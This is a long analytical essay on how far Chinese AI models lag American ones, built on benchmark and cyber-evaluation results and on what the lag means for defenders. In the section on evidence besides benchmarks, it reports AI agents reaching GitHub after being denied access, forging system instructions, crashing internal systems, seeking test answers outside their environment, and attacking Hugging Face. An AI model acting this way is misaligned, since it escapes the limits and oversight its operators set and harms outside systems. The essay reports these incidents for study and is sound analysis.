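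CAISI also has a stake in the result, because it belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which administers the controls on selling advanced chips to China. A long Chinese lag makes those controls look effective, and McGuire drew that conclusion when V4 came out. DeepSeek has a commercial interest in a short one. However, CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly. Tveit Ihle's similar estimate for private tests, from a Norwegian institute, also makes it less likely that CAISI's figure merely reflects American interests.

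The choice of benchmarks is harder to defend as neutral. Committing to them in advance prevents CAISI from picking tests after seeing V4's scores, but Chinese models might already have been known to struggle on some of them. CAISI gives each domain equal weight. Cyber and abstract reasoning had one test each in V4's evaluation, and PortBench was one of two in software engineering, so these three tests, where V4 did worst, carry about half the weight. V4 also attempted only some of the cyber tasks, and CAISI estimated the rest with its statistical model. Someone who cared mainly about mathematics and science would weight the domains differently and get a shorter lag.

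A single ability rating also poorly describes a model whose abilities are uneven. V4 matched GPT-5.5 on one mathematics contest but solved less than half as many hacking tasks. The one-parameter statistical model averages over such differences and, unlike Epoch AI's version, treats every task as equally good at separating strong AI models from weak ones.

CAISI found V4 cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model left after CAISI ruled out those that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token (the small pieces of text that models read and write). CAISI counted only the tasks that both models solved, and it excluded PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 for technical reasons. Customers also pay for failed attempts, so V4 could be worse value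 on difficult work than these figures suggest.

But the way CAISI ran the tests may also have lowered V4's scores. It capped each model at 500,000 or one million tokens per task, depending on the benchmark. The Hindustan Times describes a Georgia Tech study in which a DeepSeek model used 23 times as many tokens as its OpenAI rival to reach essentially the same result. A model that uses many tokens but costs little per token may do worse under a token limit than under a dollar limit.

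These objections are good reasons to treat the eight-month estimate as approximate, but they offer little support for the two-month estimate, which depends on benchmarks chosen by the company selling the model.

### Other estimates

Estimates of the general lag differ partly because they compare different groups of models. Epoch AI's seven-month average is the lag of Chinese models behind American ones, while its four-month figure for 2026 is the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones. An earlier Epoch AI comparison, from October 2025, found a slightly smaller open-weight lag of three months and 7 points. The two series overlap because the best open-weight models are often Chinese, and when the best one is Chinese, China's lag can't be longer than the open-weight lag. The drop from seven months to four could therefore be a real improvement since the early years, but the two averages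 alone are not enough to show it.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) use a different set of benchmarks for each of three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agentic work, in which models carry out long tasks with tools. They argue that a benchmark should be used only for the period in which it separated the best models. For each era, they measure how long open models took to match the first strong closed model. In the reasoning era, that took 8.5 months. In the agentic era, K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 in six months.

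Cloutier and colleagues conclude that open models are catching up faster each time. But they measure the lag from the beginning of an era, and the leader keeps releasing new models after that. By the time K2.6 matched Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Kimi K3 also scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their combined tests, yet they preferred Fable 5 for their daily work.

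Some estimates give the lag as a percentage rather than a length of time. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percentage points. Bloomberg Intelligence reported a gap of 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026).

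Two later estimates did give the lag in months. In September the software organisation Mozilla put open-weight models three to six months behind. In December, 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* estimated a lag of six and a half months across dozens of tests.

| Date | Source | Estimate | What it compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data to December 2025 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | Chinese and American models since 2023 |
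| 2026 | Stanford AI Index | 2.7 percentage points | Best Chinese and American models |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek | 3 to 6 months | V4 and the frontier, in DeepSeek's own judgement |
| May 2026 | CAISI | 8 months | V4 and American models, partly on private tests |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months and 8 points on average | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026 |
| June 2026 | Tveit Ihle, in the Hindustan Times | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones | Chinese and American models before GLM-5.2 |
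| July 2026 | scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | Kimi K3 and American models on Epoch AI's scale |
| August 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues | 4.8 and 6 months | Time for open models to match Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 |
| September 2026 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | 3 to 6 months | Open-weight models and the frontier |
| December 2026 | 80,000 Hours | 6.5 months | Chinese and American models across dozens of tests |

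The higher estimates in months seem more plausible for unfamiliar tasks, and the lower ones for work that public benchmarks cover well.

### The autumn 2026 figures

By November, reports had begun to describe a widening gap, which they linked to tighter controls on chips and distillation. Tom's Hardware projected that the lag would grow from Mozilla's range of three to six months to an estimated maximum of nine if limits on distillation slowed Chinese developers further. In October, the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* had also put the existing lag at three to six months, and quoted an estimate by Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington that it could almost double without distillation. Neither article showed that China had already fallen nine months behind.

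Tom's Hardware also cited an Epoch AI finding of a "six-to-seven-month gap in intelligence" between Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. The finding comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which compared GLM-5.3 with the closed frontier only on an index of cyber ability, so it is weak evidence about whether the general lag had grown.

The widening looks larger on Artificial Analysis's index, but Artificial Analysis changed its method between August and November. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported August scores of 60 for both GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, against 63 for Claude Opus 5. By November the gap between the best Chinese and American models had grown from 3 points to 18. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 13 points less than K3 had in August, and since Moonshot is unlikely to have released a much worse model, the change of method probably accounts for most of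 that drop. American developers also released stronger models that autumn, but the scores can't show how much of the widening came from those models.

### Nearly level and eight months behind

The same two models can reasonably be described as nearly level or as eight months apart, depending on which benchmarks are compared. On six of the nine benchmarks that CAISI gave the Chinese model DeepSeek V4, GPT-5.5 led by an average of only 4 points. On the other three, which covered hacking, rewriting programs and abstract puzzles, GPT-5.5 led by an average of 35 points.

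Item Response Theory predicts differences of this kind even for a model that is equally good at everything. With a fixed advantage of 460 points, GPT-5.5 should beat V4 by 9 percentage points on tasks that V4 solves 90% of the time, and by 51 percentage points on tasks that V4 solves 10% of the time. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 show the same pattern. Exame reports that GLM-5.2 scored 81 and Opus 4.8 scored 85 on a test of work in a computer terminal, but that they scored 13 and 26 on long programming tasks.

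A percentage gap can shrink because a test has become too easy. If the follower stays exactly eight months behind while both countries' models improve, the difference between their scores on an old test falls towards zero as both approach 100%. The gap reported by Bloomberg Intelligence fell from 9% to 6% in a month. This may reflect real progress, since GLM-5.2 was a strong model, but a test that had become too easy could produce the same fall.

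Converting a score into months doesn't correct for tests that favour one side's strengths. scaling01 found that Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's. Agent tasks and short programming problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index at the time, and scaling01 regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness rather than general ability. A company choosing a model for routine office software might sensibly use the shorter figure, while a government worried about what K3 could do on a difficult, unfamiliar task would have more reason to use the longer one.

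## What tests of released models can miss

Public tests measure a model as its developer released it and as the tester chose to run it. A country may have better models that it hasn't released, and a determined user may get better performance from a released model than a tester did. Some of these omissions make the measured lag too short and others make it too long.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

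Most estimates of the lag count the months between release dates. They understate the lag if the leader holds its finished models back for longer than the follower does. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and starts selling it in April, and a Chinese company finishes an equally good one in August and releases it that month. The release dates are four months apart, but the Chinese company was seven months behind.

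In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic take months to release a model and that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, probably takes days. Chinese developers can use that extra time to keep raising their benchmark scores. Lambert considers it very likely that OpenAI and Anthropic have far better models internally than Zhipu or Moonshot, though he is judging from outside.

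Leaving out restricted models has a similar effect. Anthropic offers its Mythos models only to vetted organisations, but the American government's testers tested one of them for CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). They used ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and the restricted Mythos Preview scored 57%. The American lead was about 19 points among models on general sale and 36 points with Mythos Preview included.

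A follower can also hold models back, which would make the measured lag longer than the real one. In August 2026, Zhipu openly delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In June, the Chinese security company 360 had claimed that its Tulongfeng system, which combines AI models with security data and automated tools, matched Mythos at finding flaws. Nobody had independently verified that claim when CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reported it.

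Much less is known about secret Chinese models. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, said it is "quite possible they have things privately that are really, really good", but he gave no example. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes three scenarios for a Chinese model of Mythos's class. In one, the "black box", only laboratories and ministries ever use the model and outsiders hear rumours. Secrecy could become more common. Colville's *AI Under Heaven—01* cites a Reuters report that Chinese leaders have discussed limiting foreign access to some AI products.

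A large secret model would need a great many chips, which China is short of. Companies also have reasons to show off their best work. Lambert says Zhipu's benchmark results directly affect its share price. A ministry could more easily take a model that a company has already trained and improve it in private.

### What a better-equipped user could add

Elicitation means drawing out the most a model can do, through prompting, tools, further training or larger budgets. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AISI in July 2026, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI added that its set-up probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it had made no special effort at elicitation.

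Small changes in prompting can affect a score. CAISI ran its mathematics tests with a prompt from Zhipu that told the model to explain its answer, state it exactly and give a level of confidence. Scores were 5–10% lower without it. Scores also depend on scaffolding, the software that supplies a model's tools and returns the results of each action. A model that learned to work with one set of tools may issue the wrong commands with another or stop early. CAISI says its scores on one programming test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolding and token budgets.

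A token limit lowers a model's score if the model could have solved more tasks with more tokens. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at a short task and 100 million for each run through a simulated company network. To check the first limit, it repeated the short-task test with 50 million tokens and a larger set of problems. The open models still matched the same closed models, so the limit probably explains little of the lag on short tasks.

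Capping spending instead of tokens would have favoured the open models more. At the prices AISI used, a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4, so the price of one Opus run would buy about 70 V4 runs. A small independent test, *deepseek v4 thinks different*, similarly argues that cost limits most real users before any token cap does. It also found that V4 alone added little to what open models could do, but that V4 combined with GLM-5.1 added noticeably more.

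An attacker who can afford many attempts needs only one to succeed. UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3 got about halfway through the simulated attack on average, but finished it in one of ten attempts. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 65% in ten attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰) and about 90% in 22. However, one success in ten attempts is weak evidence that the true rate is 10%. A failed attempt on a real network might also alert its owners, whereas the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

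Further training can make a bigger difference than any of these. Zhipu built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, adding only more training on practice tasks. According to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*, Zhipu reported that this raised its ExploitBench score from 24.4% to 54.4% and its score on a test of work in a computer terminal from 4.6 to 28.3. GLM-5.3 came out 59 days after GLM-5.2. CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 may have been accurate but given little warning of what the same base model could do in August.

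Anyone with GLM-5.2's weights could have tried something similar, though few have Zhipu's chips and expertise. A state could also train the model on data that companies lack, such as its own hackers' records of past operations. It could remove the model's trained refusals, which CAISI left in place in every model it tested. Removing them would have helped little on ExploitBench, where GLM-5.2 never refused a task, but might matter more in biology, where the model declined some sensitive questions.

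Better elicitation improves the leader's models too, so it shortens the lag only if the follower gains more. But for a threshold risk, all of the follower's gain counts toward the threshold, because the victim of an attack is no safer if an American model has improved as well.

### Behind overall but close in one field

A country's average lag can hide a shorter one in a dangerous field. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be level overall with an American model from December 2025, but level in cyber with one from February 2026. That put it about six months behind overall and about four months behind in cyber.

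GLM-5.3 was more uneven, according to Zhipu's unverified figures. It scored 84.5% at finding and confirming software flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, but 54.4% at turning flaws into working attacks, against 78.0%. In Anthropic's own tests of this second skill, GLM-5.3 scored close to the older Mythos Preview (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*). A military unit with its own skilled hackers might only want help finding flaws, and for that GLM-5.3 may have been almost as useful as Mythos 5.

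Lambert thinks GLM-5.3 is probably narrower than its American rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic have to serve customers who use their models in many different ways, while a company with less widely adopted models can, so far, concentrate on the most valuable uses. For example, Zhipu's flagship models have not handled images, so an army that wanted to search satellite photographs would need a different model, however well GLM-5.3 writes code.

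Even within one field, a single score can hide the ability that matters most. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, but all of that came from less serious steps. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker hijack the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. K3's overall cyber rating was also unusually uncertain because Moonshot's hosting allowed only some tests and the rating was based on ExploitBench alone.

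### Evidence besides benchmarks

User reports can reveal strengths that official tests miss. The security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). CAISI's harder tests, however, showed a clear American lead. Both findings can be right because a company using a model for everyday work may rarely give it a task that only the strongest models can do.

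Chip stocks and data centres help set an upper limit on the models a country could be training in secret, but they are a weaker guide to how good those models are. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, based on a visit to China's World AI Conference, describes the chip shortage as something Chinese laboratories now manage, partly by having engineers spend time adapting models to domestic chips. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie was more pessimistic early in the year, when CNAS quotes him as saying that the gap with the United States might be widening.

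Procurement notices show what an army wants to buy. CNAS cites an analysis of Chinese military purchasing that found growing adoption of models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, with some units beginning to use them for intelligence work. Researchers at Beihang University, which works closely with the military, have filed patents for using DeepSeek to improve drone swarms' decisions. Job advertisements can offer similar clues about a laboratory's plans, but none of these sources shows whether the resulting system works.

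Technical papers contain more detail, but the developer chooses what goes in them. In *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville reviewed the papers that Chinese laboratories published in 2026 for signs of AI agents misbehaving during training and tests. DeepSeek was the most forthcoming. It reported that its model had reached the code-sharing site GitHub after being denied access by other routes, tried to forge system instructions and brought down internal systems. Moonshot wrote that K3 sometimes crashed its systems, but didn't mention the model's tendency to look for answers outside its test environment. The American start-up Frontier Security saw K3 do this in August, in an environment that mistakenly allowed access to GitHub. Colville considers MiniMax the most opaque.

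None of the papers reports an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or damaging an outsider's systems, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. One explanation is that Chinese models are less capable. Thorbecke reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has wondered whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to face the kind of risk American companies describe. But Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, not to the public. The public first learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim, and Colville thinks disclosure by victims is also less reliable in China. The lack of reported incidents is therefore weak evidence of a long lag.

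Zhipu's list of software flaws briefly offered a better check. The company said its work with GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Zhipu set up a public ledger to track them, and 53 were public at launch. The maintainers of the affected software could confirm whether each published flaw was real, and a developer can't raise its score on such a list by training on an old test.

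Zhipu later removed the ledger from its website and said it would publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. This left outsiders with a large total they mostly could not verify. The Chinese government can see much more, because a 2021 regulation requires companies to report vulnerabilities to it before disclosing them publicly. CNAS argues that the regulation gives Chinese intelligence early access to the flaws.

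Intelligence services may be the only outsiders able to learn about an unreleased model, for instance by obtaining its test results. CNAS thinks that fully assessing how the Chinese military uses AI in operations probably requires classified work. But independent researchers can't check its conclusions.

### Faster assessments

When CNAS published its report in June 2026, the US Department of Commerce had released only three assessments of Chinese models, and it had released each one weeks or months after finishing the analysis. CNAS proposed a public report within 72 hours of every major release by China's seven leading developers, and a classified supplement for the government within 96 hours. It suggested giving CAISI $10–20 million a year for the work.

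CNAS wants a classified programme at the Department of Energy's laboratories to test how a Chinese model performs at military planning, autonomous hacking or designing biological weapons. Officials could run these tests without sending sensitive questions through a commercial cloud company, and the laboratories would then write summaries that could be published.

CAISI took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2. The joint British and American report on K3 came out after seven days, but it covered only a few tests. Three days is enough to run standard tests but not to find out what weeks of further training could add. A 72-hour report would therefore be most useful as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, with a fuller version to follow. When a developer delays publishing the weights, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3, testers could do some of this work in the weeks before anyone can download the model.

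To be useful to officials, an estimate should include a range, a date, the domain and the level of elicitation. AISI's finding could be written as "In July 2026, the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber, using standard tools and no further training." An estimate should also specify whether the comparison includes restricted models. GLM-5.3 appeared within weeks of AISI's report, so even a careful estimate can quickly go out of date.

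### The cost of a wrong estimate

If a government underestimates a follower, its defenders may still be repairing their systems when attacks begin. American officials similarly expected the first Soviet atomic bomb later than it came. Overestimating a follower can lead a government to rush its own developers through safety testing or to drop export controls that are working. Thorbecke argues that American lawmakers have used China as an excuse for not regulating AI.

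Which mistake is worse depends on the decision. Suppose repairing a hospital network now costs C, an attack on the unrepaired network would cost L, and the follower will be able to attack before the next chance to make repairs with probability p. If the follower would attack as soon as it could and the repairs would stop it, the repairs are worth making when p × L is greater than C. If an attack would cost 20 times as much as the repairs, any chance above 5% justifies them. Repairs made earlier than necessary still protect against ordinary criminals.

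A government could sensibly plan its repairs around the shortest plausible lag, but it would need much stronger evidence that the lag was that short before letting its developers skip safety tests to stay ahead. Otherwise, it might accept a real danger to outpace a follower that isn't close behind.

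## What defenders can do with the months of lead

An American lead protects a hospital or a bank only if someone uses the time to make its systems harder to attack. AISI uses the term "preparation time" for the period in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before equally capable models become available without the same safeguards. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described a similar but slightly broader "adaptation buffer". It covers any defence that people can prepare once they know what attackers will soon be able to do, whether or not the defence uses AI.

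### Months of exposure

Suppose defenders need D months after first getting access to a new capability to protect themselves against it, and the follower reaches that capability τ months after the leader. If the defenders start as soon as the leader has the capability, they are exposed for D − τ months, or not at all if τ is at least D. If D is nine months, a four-month lag leaves them exposed for five months and a seven-month lag for two. Each month they wait before starting adds a month of exposure, up to the full nine months if they start only when the follower reaches the capability.

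| Lag | Exposure if defenders start at once | If they start 3 months late | If they start when the follower arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5 months | 8 months | 9 months |
| 7 months | 2 months | 5 months | 9 months |

As the last column shows, defenders gain nothing from a lead they don't use, however long it is. Even a three-month delay in using a seven-month lead leaves them with only four months.

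The formula treats defenders as unprotected until all the work is finished, but repairs usually take effect one system at a time. If 900 systems are vulnerable and defenders repair 100 each month, 500 are still vulnerable when a follower arrives after four months. That number falls to zero over the next five months, which adds up to 1,250 system-months of exposure (an average of 250 systems for five months). If the follower arrives after seven months, the total is 200. The three extra months of lead would cut exposure by 84%, and by more if defenders repaired the most important systems first. Some owners never install the repair, however, and a longer lead doesn't protect their systems.

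The lag hurts the follower's own defenders. If hostile American users had a capability τ months before Chinese defenders did, and the defenders then needed D months, they would be exposed for D + τ months, or 13 months if D is nine and τ is four. In June 2026, Zhou Hongyi, chief executive of the Chinese security company 360, said China would face unacceptable risks if American organisations could scan its critical networks with advanced models and Chinese companies had nothing comparable, according to ChinaTechNews's *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026). Chinese defenders could shorten their exposure by renting a foreign model or making ordinary repairs without AI.

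### Toner's case for adaptation

Toner was answering a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep AI that could cause catastrophes away from malicious actors indefinitely. They would track advanced chips, guard model weights and build safeguards into models. She agrees that AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a novel pathogen, and that someone will try. But she doubts such controls can work for long, because the cost of reproducing any given capability falls so fast. Something that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later.

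Export controls on chips might still limit how many countries can train the best models, since that can take hundreds of thousands of chips. Toner thinks it is much harder to keep everyone away from a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. She compares this to a world in which an atomic bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* adds that even with enriched uranium as a physical bottleneck, real nuclear controls have taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

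Toner would rather put the effort into making attacks less damaging. In cybersecurity, she suggests teaching infrastructure operators about the attacks they will soon face, building each new frontier capability into widely used defensive software before attackers get it, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had already argued for such work in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), which defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability that has spread to a given extent.

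She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay the spread of a capability, and she supports the existing practice of keeping frontier models private for months or years before open equivalents appear. The other is to predict dangerous capabilities earlier. If defenders need nine months to prepare and the follower lags by four, they are exposed for five months. A good forecast that lets them start two months before the leader's model has the capability cuts that to three. Her disagreement with supporters of nonproliferation is narrower than her title suggests. She accepts temporary delay but thinks permanent denial would fail and require invasive surveillance.

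Toner worries that adaptation may not be enough, because operators may find their systems too hard to overhaul, or a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. GLM-5.3 came close to the second case, since Zhipu made it by further training a base model whose weights were already public. Very fast progress would also make adaptation harder. If the leader reached a new dangerous capability every four months and each took nine months to prepare for, defenders would have to work on two or three at a time.

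### The lag in cyber capability

In July 2026, AISI reported a cyber lag of four to seven months, shorter than the six to ten months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Defenders who need nine months would be exposed for two to five months under the 2026 lag, compared with at most three under the 2025 lag.

In one of its two measures of the lag, AISI gave models 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. Eighteen were for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and eight were for experts with at least ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

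The other test was the 32-step simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 did worse than another model seven months older than it, one that was not at the frontier even when it came out. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than the 70 tasks because it has only a few simulated networks. It also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. In *Import AI 465*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark leans towards the second explanation. He thinks open models can look strong but lack some of the best closed models' ability to generalise.

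At advertised prices, the open models were much cheaper on the long network runs and on other tasks. On tasks that both models in a pair always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4 cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. An attacker who can wait five months for V4 to match Opus 4.5 can make about 45 times as many attempts at such tasks for the same money. Defenders can use the same cheap models to check more of their own code.

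UK AISI and CAISI found a wider gap when they tested Kimi K3 later that month. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the scores on ExploitBench, the test of turning known browser flaws into attacks, in more detail:

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Tasks ending in full control of the target, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
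| Steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the full network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models completed it in six and seven. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company on its own if someone told it to and gave it a way into the network. Its safeguards did not stop it in any of the tests. K3's general scores were much better than its cyber scores. The Decoder suggests this may be because K3 learned mostly from Claude's answers on other subjects, since Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests.

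A small difference in skill may separate a model that finishes one attack in ten from one that finishes six or seven. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that got each step right about 93% of the time would finish one attack in ten. At 97% it would finish more than a third, and at nearly 99% it would finish two in three. Real steps vary in difficulty, but the arithmetic suggests that a follower's success rate on complete attacks could rise very quickly after a long period near zero.

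AISI planned to run the same tests on K3 as on GLM-5.2 once Moonshot had published the weights, but no results seem to be public. By the end of August, a stronger open model, GLM-5.3, was available. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 built complete browser attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for its own Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). The difference of six could easily be chance. Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 just over four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, also put GLM-5.3's lag at about four months.

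Anthropic has a commercial reason to warn about open rivals, but an outside company, Irregular, also rated GLM-5.3 the strongest open model it had tested. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than Mythos Preview, completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. So in August GLM-5.3 roughly matched the American frontier of April, but the frontier had since advanced.

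Anyone who concluded from the K3 report that open models could not yet take over a browser had only about five weeks before Zhipu published the weights of one that could.

### Tests that put Chinese models level

Other testers have found almost no lag. In June 2026, security researchers judged GLM-5.2 equal to Anthropic's Mythos at some kinds of bug-finding, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by ChinaTechNews. The security company Semgrep said GLM-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on some benchmarks. Researchers found that both GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 could match Mythos at finding bugs when given extra prompting.

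In November the Israeli company A Security ranked two Chinese models first and second at finding software flaws. It built web applications with 14 planted flaws each, so that no model could have seen them in training. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, at $0.81 per flaw. GLM-5.3 found 86% per run and was the only model to find every flaw at least once in three runs. The best of the five American models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, also found 86% per run, at $9.54 per flaw. First and second place were one flaw apart (13 and 12 of 14), and the comparison left out Anthropic's models.

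The testing company Vals AI had models attack two simulated corporate networks. The Geek's Russian report on the results, *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, says a DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks on average, while OpenAI's Daybreak, a cyber model available only to trusted partners, completed 81%. An attack cost $2–3 with DeepSeek, compared with $17–46 with OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol.

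Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the models had to do. Finding a flaw is easier than building a working attack from it, and a single attack is easier than a long chain of them. A Security's software also did some of the planning by dividing the work among four agents and giving every model the same 100 leads to check. In Vals AI's networks, the models followed instructions with several steps. Lawfare describes an evaluation with the same pattern, in which Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, was competitive on structured security tasks but worse than American models at discovering and exploiting flaws.

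Some of these tests may also be too easy, or too noisy, to separate the best models. On one Vals AI cyber leaderboard, the models ranked 10th to 22nd were within about three points of one another, and GLM-5.3 was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. The government institutes also ran the American models with their system-level safeguards off, which most private testers can't do. A commercial test may therefore understate what the American models can do, though it may better reflect what an ordinary customer gets.

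Defenders should plan around the lag for the attack that worries them. A shop with ordinary flaws in its website should probably assume it has no lead. A browser maker had about four months in 2026, and the owner of a network that only a long autonomous attack could breach may have had closer to seven.

### How defenders used the time

American developers have tried to give defenders time to prepare by releasing their best cyber models to them first. Anthropic restricted Mythos to vetted organisations, and OpenAI set up the Daybreak programme. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model with extra training in finding previously unknown flaws and judging their severity. The model did better than the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's internal test, which uses the current code of open-source projects.

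Zhipu adopted a shorter version of this policy for GLM-5.3, delaying publication of the weights by two weeks. Axios reported that Zhipu gave selected security partners access in controlled environments before publication and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. Two weeks may have been long enough to repair a few urgent flaws, but it is only about a twentieth of a nine-month programme.

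Restrictions can also keep a model from people who need it for defence. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents, American frontier models refused to help because of their safeguards, so it used GLM-5.2. In June the Trump administration barred all foreigners from using one of Anthropic's latest models, and Anthropic took it offline for more than two weeks. An allied bank that gets access three months after an American one has three months less to prepare, even though the American lead over China is unchanged. Saif Khan, who worked on export restrictions under President Biden, argued at the time that the United States should use Mythos and similar models as much as possible to strengthen its defences while it had the advantage.

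Price could also weaken the restrictions. Rayan Krishnan, the head of Vals AI, thinks cheap open models give security specialists a strong incentive to avoid closed ones. If specialists do avoid them, trusted-access programmes will reach fewer defenders than their designers hoped.

Governments have mostly used the time to issue warnings. In April 2026, AISI saw jumps in cyber ability in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which prompted international calls to act. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to invest in basic security and to use AI in their defences. MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* reported a warning from AISI that open models could soon have abilities similar to those of Mythos. Warnings can get defenders started sooner, but they don't measure how many defenders have acted.

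### How fast repairs reach users

Before a fix protects anyone, someone has to find and confirm the flaw, write and test the fix, and get users to install it. AI has sped up the finding. Zhipu rated 1,097 of the 2,436 flaws it announced with GLM-5.3 as medium to high severity. All but 53 of the 2,436 were still under embargo while it notified the affected projects, according to My Big Plunge. These numbers suggest how large a backlog one company's model can create. They describe a single day, so they don't show how quickly maintainers work, and disclosure of a flaw doesn't mean that users have installed a fix.

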